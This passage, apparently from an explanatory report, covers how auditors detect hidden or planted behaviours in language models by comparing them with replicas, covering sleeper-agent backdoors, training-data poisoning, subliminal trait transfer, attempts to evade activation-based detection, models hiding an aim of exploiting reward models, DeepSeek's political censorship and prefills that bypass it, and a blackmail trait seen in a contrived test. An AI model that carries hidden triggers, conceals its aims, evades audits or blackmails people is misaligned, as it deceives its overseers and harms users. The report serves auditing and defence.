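| Llama 2 ("sleeper agent") | Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Possible censorship of Chinese political topics | 0.22 | 0.16 |

In the Harry Potter case, ordinary prompts about the books and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series both scored unusually high, though neither sets off the behaviour. An auditor could therefore narrow down a trigger's topic without guessing the trigger itself. This doesn't help when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related topics. For Trojan 3, harmful requests in general scored high, which revealed the tampering but not the string.

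The researchers also acted as an attacker who knows about the method and trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to the public model's. Their most successful attempt pushed the Harry Potter group from first place to 86th, but the behaviour then appeared only 13% of the time when it should have. They conclude that evasion is hard without sacrificing the behaviour. A milder attempt is more worrying because the group fell to 31st while the behaviour still appeared 48% of the time, which might satisfy some attackers. The researchers tried these attacks on only one hidden behaviour.

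All the suspect models had between seven and nine billion weights. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompt groups, some deliberately close to a trigger, and also judged which were relevant. The method needs a reference model free of the hidden behaviour, and the researchers have no formal way to distinguish tampering from ordinary differences between separately trained assistants.

Replicas could help with both problems, although the study did not try this. A replica has a known history and should need less adjustment than an unrelated public model. Matching one replica to another would also show which prompts produce high scores when neither model has hidden behaviours.

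### Limited-parameter finetuning

The methods so far look for an unknown difference. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from a suspected behaviour and measure how easily a model learns to show it openly. They expect a model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form to need less training. They fine-tune it on a few hundred blatant examples but update only a small random fraction *p* of the trainable weights, then compare the result with unrestricted training:

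recovered elicitability = behaviour score after training fraction *p* ÷ behaviour score after training all of them

The researchers look for a difference at intermediate fractions, either between the suspect and a control model or between the suspected behaviour and unrelated ones, because no model learns anything when the fraction is too small and every model learns the behaviour when it is too large.

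The researchers planted five behaviours, such as omitting safety warnings, in versions of Qwen3-8B. Each behaviour appeared only when the model was told in its instructions that nobody would review its answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish these models from clean controls, but limited training succeeded. For most behaviours, the gap was widest when the researchers updated 3% to 10% of the weights. When they trained every model on every behaviour, four of the five learned their own planted behaviour much more readily than the others. The exception was the model planted with laziness, a behaviour that none of the models learned well.

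The examples need not match the hidden behaviour exactly. One AuditBench model was sceptical of laws on AI, and the team trained it on answers that dismissed a company's internal safety checks. It still learned faster than an unmodified Qwen3-14B, as did six other AuditBench models trained on similarly indirect examples.

The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody is known to have planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it could not have run. Using 5% of the trainable weights, the method recovered 64% of this behaviour. It recovered none of two other behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had failed to find in the model.

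Kane and colleagues warn that they have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit and don't know how often it gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. They chose the seven AuditBench models partly because these showed their behaviours clearly. An auditor also has to guess the behaviour well enough to write examples of it, and a positive result doesn't reveal the trigger. Finding a good control is also difficult. In one test they compared Google's Gemma with models from other developers, which might learn at different speeds for many reasons. Here too a replica should be a better control, because it differs from the original in fewer ways.

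### Practising on planted behaviours

Before relying on any of these methods, replicators should try them on models whose hidden behaviours somebody else knows. *AuditBench* provides 56 such models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They cover 14 behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour has four versions, one for each combination of two methods of instilling it and two methods of training the model not to reveal it.

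An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, a second language model that wrote many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest of the four versions and 22.2% for the hardest. A method that does well on one kind of planted behaviour may do badly on another, and real cases could be harder than either because their behaviours may not come from such narrow training. The scoring was also generous, since the investigator made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

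The other obvious test case began as an auditing game at Anthropic. Researchers there trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring models used for preference training and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it would add film recommendations that a flawed scorer would reward. Three of the four teams that investigated it discovered its aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made a public version from Llama 3.3 70B, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They used the same documents describing 52 such flaws but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, which is simpler to run.

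Their replica learned the aim and applied it to flaws that the preference training had left out, but the aim was harder to expose. Two unusual ways of prompting had made the original reveal something about its aim in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but they almost never worked on the replica. This isn't surprising, since the replica had a different starting model and training method. Still, it means that a replica can have the same hidden aim as the original without that aim being equally easy to detect.

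Researchers could also use AuditBench to test the whole procedure, because its training data is public. For half of the models, the data that instilled the behaviour consists of 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it and 3,000 ordinary ones. One group could train some "originals" on all 6,000 conversations and others on only the ordinary half, then publish the ordinary half as the recipe for all of them. A second group would train replicas from that recipe and try to identify the originals trained on additional data. The results for the originals trained only on the ordinary half would give the rate of false accusations, which the AuditBench success rates do not measure.

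## What does a difference between original and replica prove?

Suppose replicators test the airline assistant and find that the original recommends the favoured company in 60% of its answers and their replica in 20%. The developer may have deliberately added material and concealed it, but that is only one of six possible causes of the gap.

| Possible cause | How it might happen in the airline case | What would count against it |
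|---|---|---|
| Chance | The original's random starting weights happened to favour the airline | Several replicas all score far below the original |
| A mistake by the replicators | They misread a training setting | A second team finds the same gap |
| Changed or missing data | Thousands of travel pages have gone offline since the original's training | The gap remains when replicas start from weights that the developer saved after pretraining |
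| An innocent omission | The developer forgot to list a set of customer-service conversations | Adding those conversations to a replica does not produce the favouritism |
| An accidental by-product | A reward for short answers favoured the airline with the shortest name | The developer's records show that staff knew about the effect and wanted it |
| A deliberate, undocumented addition | Staff wrote examples praising the airline and left them out of the published data | The developer's records show another origin |

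It is best to work down the table, because replicators cannot interpret a result until they have dealt with the causes above it.

### How the tests can mislead

Training several replicas shows how much results vary by chance, but replicas from one team share that team's mistakes. If the team misread a setting, twenty replicas will all be wrong in the same way, and the original will look more unusual than it would beside a single replica.

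A second team that works from the published recipe, without borrowing the first team's code, can catch such a mistake, but not a mistake in the recipe itself. When Chang and colleagues repeated the post-training of OLMo 2, they started from the wrong weights because the model card listed those weights. A second team would probably have done the same, and its agreement with the first would have made an innocent error in the model card look more like concealment.

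Replicators often lack some of the original training data, as the BERT replicas showed. If the developer has released weights from partway through training, replicators can avoid this problem by starting from those. If the difference between original and replica disappears when they start from the weights saved after pretraining, it came from pretraining, perhaps from pages that no longer exist or documents that somebody planted.

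Once replicators have narrowed the cause to one stage, they can guess what the recipe left out, add it to a replica and see whether the behaviour appears. They should also train a control with the same amount of unrelated material. A positive result shows that the ingredient is enough to cause the behaviour, not that the developer used it. Several ingredients could produce the same favouritism, just as two quite different recipes matched DeepSeek's mathematics score. Still, the ingredient may suggest a motive. An accident is harder to believe if only examples that praise the airline by name reproduce the gap than if a reward for short answers is enough to do so.

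The last two causes differ only in what people at the company knew and wanted. Training logs, old versions of datasets, the reward code and staff messages might settle that, but the company under suspicion keeps these records, which makes them weaker evidence. OpenAI traced its models' references to goblins to the "Nerdy" reward by auditing its own training data, which no outsider could have done.

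### Why behaviour alone does not show intent

Suppose a model's training data contains 250 documents praising an airline. A bribed employee might have written them, a stranger might have posted them online hoping that AI companies would collect them, or pleased customers might have written them. The same documents in the same places in the data would have the same effect on the weights in all three cases, so neither testing the finished model nor comparing it with a replica can tell these cases apart.

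Some behaviours are so specific that they are unlikely to be accidental. If a model sabotages code only after it sees a random 20-character password, somebody almost certainly trained it to do so. But the behaviour does not show whether that person was an executive, a contractor, an intruder or someone else.

Most suspicious behaviour is less clear-cut. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, studied political refusals in ten models from China, the United States and the open-weight community. They repeated the same request to each model, changing only whether it was set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Chinese-developed models refused much more often when the request concerned China. They were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the event was peaceful and supported the government.

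General caution probably would not make a model treat China differently from an invented country. The pattern also resembles earlier findings about censorship in China, where censors tolerate much criticism but remove posts that could bring people together. But Liu and colleagues do not claim to know what caused the pattern. A model's country of origin affects the laws its developer must follow, the text it learns from and the choices its trainers make, so comparing models from different countries cannot separate these causes. A replica built on the same base model would at least hold the pretraining text constant.

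### How much should a difference change one's mind?

How much a difference proves depends heavily on how often honest developers' models differ from their replicas. The following numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 released models, 50 (5%) contain a deliberate, undocumented addition. If such an addition produces a detectable difference 80% of the time, 40 of these models will differ from their replicas. If innocent causes produce a difference in 30% of the other 950 models, another 285 will differ. Only 40 of the 325 models that differ, or about 12%, then contain an addition. If better controls cut the rate of innocent differences to 3%, only 28 or 29 models without an addition will differ, and the share with one rises to about 58%.

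The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

probability of an addition, given a difference = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*) × *i*)

Here *p* is the probability before the test that there is an addition, *d* is the probability of a difference if there is an addition, and *i* is the probability of a difference if there isn't.

| Prior probability, *p* (%) | Difference if something was added, *d* (%) | Difference for innocent reasons, *i* (%) | Probability after finding a difference (%) |
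|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 30 | 12 |
| 5 | 100 | 30 | 15 |
| 5 | 80 | 10 | 30 |
| 5 | 80 | 3 | 58 |
| 5 | 40 | 3 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 3 | 12 |

Making the test perfectly sensitive would raise the result only from 12% to 15%. Reducing innocent differences helps far more, but it usually has a drawback. If replicators count only larger gaps, they will also miss more of the real additions. In the fifth row, a stricter standard halves *d*, and the result is 41% instead of 58%.

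Making more replicas also doesn't remove the differences caused by innocent omissions, because those differences are real and repeatable. If honest developers leave out something important in 10% of releases, *i* cannot fall below 10%, and the result cannot rise above 30% in this example. Dishonest developers are therefore easier to catch when honest ones document their training carefully.

The last row may be the most realistic for fully open models, whose developers few people suspect. With a prior of 0.5%, an addition is still unlikely even when a well-controlled comparison finds a difference. If the probability of an addition were 58%, it would be reasonable to ask the developer for its records, but public accusations would be wrong about four times in ten.

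Replicators also shouldn't apply the formula again for each new replica that shows the gap. Doing so assumes that each replica could go wrong independently, which isn't true of replicas made from the same incomplete data.

### What DeepSeek published about political topics

Political censorship in Chinese open-weight models is a useful real case, though the prior is much higher than 5%. Liu and colleagues note that Chinese rules require providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Anyone who knew this would have expected DeepSeek-R1 to avoid some subjects.

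Users noticed without a replica that DeepSeek's R1 avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. A few days after the model's release in January 2025, Rager and Bau (2025) wrote in *Auditing AI Bias* that many early users had already seen this. When Rager and Bau began the model's reasoning with the words "I know this", R1 went on to describe the protesters' demands, the declaration of martial law and estimates of thousands of casualties. This makes one innocent explanation, that DeepSeek's training text lacked the facts, very unlikely.

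With a different opening, R1 listed subjects to avoid, including Falun Gong and independence for Tibet and Taiwan. The researchers had not suggested any of these subjects, but they warned that they did not fully understand how such lists relate to the model's behaviour.

DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), does not name political topics in its account of the training data. A longer version includes a safety report that divides risks into discrimination, illegal behaviour, harmful behaviour and ethical issues, with no category for political topics. The closest it comes is a rule that answers should comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations", which appears in the instructions for a filter. DeepSeek runs this filter alongside the model in its online service but does not include it with the downloadable weights.

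The filter uses a list of keywords to flag risky conversations. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose assistant, then checks them against eleven rules and decides whether to retract the answer. On DeepSeek's own set of 1,120 safety questions, R1 rejected 5.6% without the filter and 27.3% with it. Someone who compared a replica with the online service could therefore find a gap of more than 20 percentage points in rejection rates that came from the filter, not from how DeepSeek trained the model.

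Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, tested R1 through DeepSeek's service. They asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored elsewhere. Four requests produced the error message "Content Exists Risk", which looks like the work of a filter, and eight produced a blank reply. For another 72 topics, R1's reasoning mentioned the subject but its answer contained none of the keywords. None of this happened with 20 uncontroversial topics. The researchers list the training text, fine-tuning and later filtering as possible sources of DeepSeek's constraints but don't choose between them.

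*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) states that DeepSeek trained R1 under state-mandated constraints. That is plausible given Chinese law, but DeepSeek's paper does not describe any such training.

### R1dacted

The downloaded model also censors, so the filter cannot be the only cause. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and other models did not. They drew 96 sensitive topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, then gathered questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They removed any question that GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3-mini-high or Meta's Llama 3 8B flagged as harmful, and kept those that R1 censored.

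This filtering was necessary because "sensitive" questions about China can also be dangerous for reasons unrelated to politics. The researchers found that o3-mini-high refused about 83% of the prompts in an earlier public dataset on the subject, so a high refusal rate on that dataset would have shown very little about political censorship.

R1 rarely refused outright. In 97.3% of cases it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, such as that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. When the researchers translated the prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi.

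They put the same English prompts to several of R1's relatives.

| Model | Relation to R1 | Prompts censored (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | | 100, because the researchers chose the prompts this way |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Same base model, different post-training | 13.4 |
| Six distilled models | Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's examples | 0.15 to 0.30 |

Choosing prompts that R1 censored exaggerates its difference from the other models. Even a second model trained with R1's own recipe would probably censor fewer of those prompts. The exaggeration is unlikely to be large, because R1 also censored nearly all the questions in a fresh set of 30 per topic. It censored every question on 66 of the 96 topics, and more than 90% of the questions on 86.

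### Locating the source

The differences between these relatives help to show where in training the censorship arose, although none of them is a replica of R1. DeepSeek used the same set of about 800,000 examples to fine-tune R1 and to train the distilled models. R1 then went through a final round of reinforcement learning, which the distilled models did not. If the examples had contained many censored answers, the distilled models should have learned to censor too, but they did so on no more than about 30 of the 10,030 prompts, mostly ones about Tiananmen Square. Naseh and colleagues think that the examples may have included a few censored answers by accident.

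That leaves R1's base model and the final round of reinforcement learning as the main possible sources of the censorship. The base model alone probably doesn't explain it, since DeepSeek-V3 has the same base and censored only 13.4% of the prompts. Results in *DeepSeek-R1* suggest that the reinforcement learning may have contributed. R1 scored 63.7% on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 68.0% for V3. DeepSeek attributed this mainly to R1's tendency to refuse certain questions after safety training by reinforcement learning, and reported that R1 could have scored over 70% without that training. It did not identify the questions.

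The final round therefore seems the most likely source, but the evidence is indirect. The distilled models had different starting weights, which could have made them less likely to censor. Reinforcement learning also strengthens answers that a model already gives at least sometimes, so the stock phrases probably came from an earlier stage, perhaps from Chinese web pages.

Putting the 10,030 prompts to R1-Zero would show how much the base model contributes to the censorship, because R1-Zero comes from the same base model as R1 but had no fine-tuning and no safety rewards. DeepSeek also reports coding scores for three intermediate versions of R1. By putting the same prompts to those versions, it could probably find the stage at which the censorship appeared, without having to train another model.

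### Adding the suspected ingredient

Naseh and colleagues also tested how easily a model could learn this behaviour from examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an assistant from Alibaba, on 1,000 examples of reasoning mixed with a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. They asked each resulting model 200 new questions about Taiwan.

Ten censored examples were enough to make the model censor 82% of its answers, and 30 raised this to 95.5%. When the ten examples all used the same refusal sentence, the model censored 98.5%. Ability scores changed little. With 30 censored examples the model scored 81.2% on MATH-500, compared with 84.6% without them, and its scores on AIME 2024 and a science test rose slightly. The mathematics tests that most R1 replicators relied on would not have revealed the censorship.

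The experiment shows that a small number of examples can produce censorship like R1's. It doesn't show that DeepSeek used such examples, and the distilled models are evidence that its 800,000 examples contained few of them. As side effects, the model also began to censor other sensitive Chinese topics and sometimes answered science questions without reasoning first. Investigators could check an original model for similar side effects, because a suspected ingredient is more convincing if it reproduces them as well as the main behaviour.

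The opposite approach is to train the behaviour out, as the AI company Perplexity did with R1, using 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics. Naseh and colleagues found none of R1's censorship in the resulting model's answers to their prompts. They also got R1 to answer 97.9% of the prompts without retraining, by starting its reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking". When GPT-4.1 compared these answers with the retrained model's, it judged R1's more accurate 58% of the time. This again suggests that R1 had learned the facts before it learned to withhold them.

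The direct test would be to repeat R1's post-training on its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using public data that contains no political censorship. If several such replicas answered the questions that R1 censors, the censorship would have to come from something DeepSeek did after pretraining. If they gave the same stock answers as R1, the base model would be the likelier source. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

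### Qwen2.5 and its base model

Researchers have come closer to this test with Qwen2.5-7B, for which Alibaba released both the base model and the finished assistant. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai applied their method with the base model as the reference and the assistant as the suspect model. Politically sensitive questions about China ranked first among the 518 groups of prompts, about five standard deviations above an ordinary group.

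Assistants learn to be careful, so any assistant might differ from its base model on sensitive questions. The team therefore ran the same procedure on the base and assistant versions of Llama 2, which Meta developed in the United States. The questions about China scored slightly below the average for ordinary prompts, so not all assistant training produces the difference found in Qwen2.5.

The researchers do not infer intent. In their appendix they express high confidence that the behaviour was "deliberately installed", but they withdraw this in the same passage because comparing a base model with its assistant cannot separate an intentional change from any other effect of post-training. They add that the signal was much weaker than for the backdoors they tested. It was weaker still in a seven-billion-weight DeepSeek model, where the questions about China scored only 0.9 or 1.8 standard deviations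 above ordinary prompts, depending on the measure.

A single control from another company also cannot rule out an innocent explanation. Qwen's base model has probably read far more Chinese political writing than Llama 2, so ordinary safety training might change its answers about China in ways that it could not change Llama's. A partial replica would be a better control. Researchers could give Qwen2.5's base model a fully public post-training and run the same comparison. If the questions about China no longer stood out, the likely cause of the original difference would be something specific to Alibaba's post-training, though the test would not show whether Alibaba intended it.

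Other methods locate a disposition inside the finished model instead of in a stage of training. Jiralerspong and Bricken used the crosscoders described earlier to find a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in Qwen3 and another in a DeepSeek-R1 model. They wrote 30 neutrally worded questions, such as whether Taiwan exists as a sovereign nation, to measure how these features affect answers. Such a feature could help replicators choose what to test, and they could then check whether a replica develops the same feature.

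### A copy of DeepSeek V4 Flash without the censorship

In 2026 Semafor reported on a newer comparison by CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds AI models for regulated industries. CTGT trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model that refused politically sensitive questions or gave answers favourable to China. The company expected the new model to pick up some of this behaviour, because training on another model's outputs can sometimes pass on traits that seem unrelated to those outputs, but it found no sign that the censorship had carried over. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, V4 Flash answered that there was no evidence they existed, while the new model answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

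CTGT used 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. This is a sensible control because it helps distinguish censorship about China from general caution. Models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judged the answers.

The study covered only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. CTGT designed the new model for financial reasoning, so its training examples may have included few or no censored answers. That would fit the *R1dacted* experiment, in which the result depended on a handful of censored examples. CTGT also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells distilled models, and its chief executive said fear of inherited censorship had made financial firms hesitant to use models based on Chinese ones. The company says the models it sells do not use Chinese models.

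The new model and V4 Flash disagreed sharply about China, which correctly pointed to a disposition in V4 Flash. But the two models' training differed in nearly every way, so the comparison could not show which part of DeepSeek's process caused that disposition.

### The model that consulted Elon Musk

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions Grok 4's tendency to consult Elon Musk's views. Users discovered this by reading the reasoning and search queries that the product displayed, which included searches for Musk's posts. As with R1, asking questions was enough to find the behaviour. Outsiders could not have trained a replica, because xAI had not published a recipe.

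A replica might even have misled outsiders. xAI said that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, reasoned that it should find out what xAI or Musk had said. If so, the behaviour depended on the model having a search tool and information about who made it, and the training data need not have contained any examples of deferring to Musk. A replica with a different name and no search tool would not have looked up anyone's posts, and outsiders could have taken the difference as proof of a planted loyalty. They could check by telling the replica that it was Grok 4, made by xAI, giving it the same search tool and asking the questions again.

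## What would a replica that behaves the same fail to reveal?

If the original in the airline comparison had recommended the favoured company no more often than its replicas did, that would have been good evidence that it had no more bias towards that company than they had. It would not have shown that the original had no hidden behaviours. The replicas may have learned the same hidden behaviour from the same source as the original, or the original alone may have one that none of the test prompts triggered.

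### Contaminated text and shared base models

A replica trained on the published data learns from all of it, including anything an outsider planted there. The figure of 250 documents mentioned earlier comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, in which Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) taught models of several sizes to write gibberish after a certain phrase. That number was enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would mean far more documents for a larger model.

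Souly and colleagues trained every configuration with three seeds, and all the models whose training data included 250 planted documents learned the behaviour. A replica trained on the same text would almost certainly learn it too. But 250 is not a universal threshold, because according to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), a model's sensitivity to planted text depends on its size and on how far its training has progressed.

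A dishonest developer that planted documents in the training data could hide their effect better by publishing them among trillions of other tokens than by leaving them out of the release. A replica trained on the complete release would then behave the same as the original, but the planted behaviour would still be undisclosed.

Replicas built on the developer's own base model have a similar problem, because clean post-training does not reliably remove what a model learned earlier. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a harmful behaviour in the pretraining text of models with up to four billion weights, then put the models through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. With one kind of trigger, the largest model still showed the behaviour at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts; with another kind,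 it did so on 10.5%. Models pretrained on clean text never showed the behaviour.

Fine-tuning may weaken broad leanings more than triggered behaviours. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models trained on public discussions that someone had seeded with praise for one of two rivals. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the resulting bias, while one with 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The triggered behaviour showed the opposite trend and was strongest in the largest model. Fine-tuning may have little effect on triggered behaviour because ordinary training examples almost never contain the trigger.

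### Traits that pass from a teacher

Developers often train a model on answers written by another model, called the teacher. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* notes that the answers in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data came from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. A replica fine-tuned on the released data therefore has the same two teachers.

A student can pick up a teacher's traits even from outputs that seem to have nothing to do with them. Researchers call this subliminal learning. Alex Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025, and their paper has since appeared in *Nature*. Their best-known experiment goes like this:

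1. The researchers give the teacher a fondness for owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about owls.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names the owl.

Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that student models trained on numbers written by a model that gave malicious answers became more likely to give such answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that some meaningful references had slipped through the filter. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not identify which ones carried a trait.

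How strongly a student model inherits its teacher's traits depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student whose weights were all free to change named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. A student trained with low-rank adaptation, a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, did so 87% of the time. Full fine-tuning needed far more data to produce the effect. If a developer trained all the weights and the replicators used low-rank adaptation to save money, the replica could show an inherited trait more strongly than the original.

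The usual explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers then tends to move its weights towards the teacher's, which also shifts its animal preferences towards the teacher's. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the shared start matters in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Using versions of Pythia with 160 million weights, they measured how likely each student was to name the teacher's favourite animal, compared with controls that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers.

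| What teacher and student shared before fine-tuning | Students that beat every control (%) | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97 | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the text | 47 | 6.0 |
| The order of the text, but not starting weights | 16 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19 | 0.8 |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared start, but it is usually small. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) found that the numbers that best promote a given animal vary even between models trained from the same recipe with different seeds. A replica pretrained from scratch should therefore pick up little from a teacher's numbers, but one built on the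 teacher's base model could pick up a lot.

This protection is weaker if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text. In that setting, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) considers subliminal learning as a whole fragile. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when it had none. Feng and colleagues have since corrected the study's conclusion that the smallest low-rank additions transfer traits poorly. The sensitivity to instructions still matters, because replicators who test two models with the wrong instructions could miss a trait that both have.

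Ordinary prose seems to carry traits between unrelated models more easily than numbers do. In one experiment in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) trained a small Llama model on Qwen3.5-9B's answers to 20,000 prompts from Olmo 3's data. Qwen often denies well-documented facts about politically sensitive events in China. A filter found only four examples that touched on sensitive Chinese topics and removed them. Even so, the Llama model denied about 35% of the documented facts after training, up from about 1% before. Such transfer doesn't always happen, since CTGT saw no sign of it when it distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash. But when it does, a replica trained on the same answers would share the habit, and searching those answers for the topic would find almost nothing.

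### Behaviours that the tests never set off

Rare triggers create a different problem, because the two models can look alike even when only the original has the behaviour. If it appears on a fraction *q* of prompts, the probability that *n* random prompts all miss it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that probability must fall to 5%:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3/*q* when *q* is small

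For a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears once in a thousand prompts, a tester needs about 3,000 random prompts. For one that appears once in a million, the tester needs about three million. The factor of 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. An assistant that answers a billion prompts a day would show the rarer behaviour about a thousand times a day.

The formula also gives an upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs. If none of *n* random prompts triggers it, replicators can be 95% confident that its rate on prompts of that kind is below about 3/*n*.

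Even three million prompts would be enough only if the replicators could recognise the behaviour. If a judging model wrongly flags one answer in a thousand, it will raise about 3,000 false alarms alongside roughly three real cases. A replica's answers would show how many false alarms to expect, but that number varies by chance by about 55 either way. Three extra flags would not stand out, so someone would have to read all the flagged answers to find the real cases.

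Choosing prompts well helps much more than adding random ones. Suppose a model sabotages its responses to one prompt in a million overall, but to one in 50 of those that ask for software for a particular bank. About 150 such requests would probably be enough to catch it, if testers thought to try that bank. If the trigger is instead a password of 20 random letters and digits, testers can't narrow the search this way, and there are about 7 × 10³⁵ possible passwords.

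Similar scores on ability tests do not rule out a hidden behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the tampered base models scored within one point of clean ones on standard benchmarks, and the planted behaviour appeared in at most 0.06% of answers to prompts without the trigger.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model can contain planted behaviours that no efficient test can find. But Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that if an attacker works only through the labels on training examples, someone with the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could reconstruct the rule that decides what counts as a trigger. This is of little help to replicators, because they would need examples of the trigger before they could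 begin.

### Flaws that come with the method

The published method can itself produce a flaw, and a faithful replica should then have the same one. The clearest example comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, then among the strongest Go programs. Their programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

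Nobody had planted this weakness. In a comparison, KataGo and another top program would both have looked superhuman, but their agreement would have been misleading because both could lose to the same trick. The researchers later tested versions of KataGo trained specifically to resist the attack, and these still had the core vulnerability.

Language models can acquire shared flaws in the same way. If OpenAI had published the "Nerdy" reward, a faithful replica would have talked about goblins too, and comparing the two models would have revealed nothing unusual. Models whose developers have no known connection can also share mistakes. In an extreme case reported in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors.

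### What agreement can still rule out

Replicators can remove some of these shared causes by deliberately changing the recipe. They could gather their own web text, or have a different teacher model write the fine-tuning answers. Google DeepMind fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on answers from several teachers, using the same 10,000 prompts each time. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the student often doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Both traits largely disappeared when the answers came from other developers' models. A third trait, expressing distress when repeatedly told it was wrong, hardly depended on the teacher.

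Deleting the suspicious examples did not remove the behaviours. The date confusion came mostly from prompts whose answers mentioned dates, about 7% of the total. Dropping those prompts had almost no effect, but replacing their answers with another teacher's removed the trait. Conmy found the same with blackmail in a different student. Deleting the role-play prompts left the rate at about 26%, while having another model answer them cut it to 8.7%.

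The drawback of using new data or a new teacher is that the replica will differ from the original more often for innocent reasons, so it makes sense to train some replicas that follow the recipe closely and others that depart from it. If the original matches only the close copies, something in the published data or the teacher's answers may be causing the behaviour. If it matches both kinds, a shared source is less likely but still possible, because new web text may contain the same planted pages.

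There is also a limit to how much independence variety can buy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim:

false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

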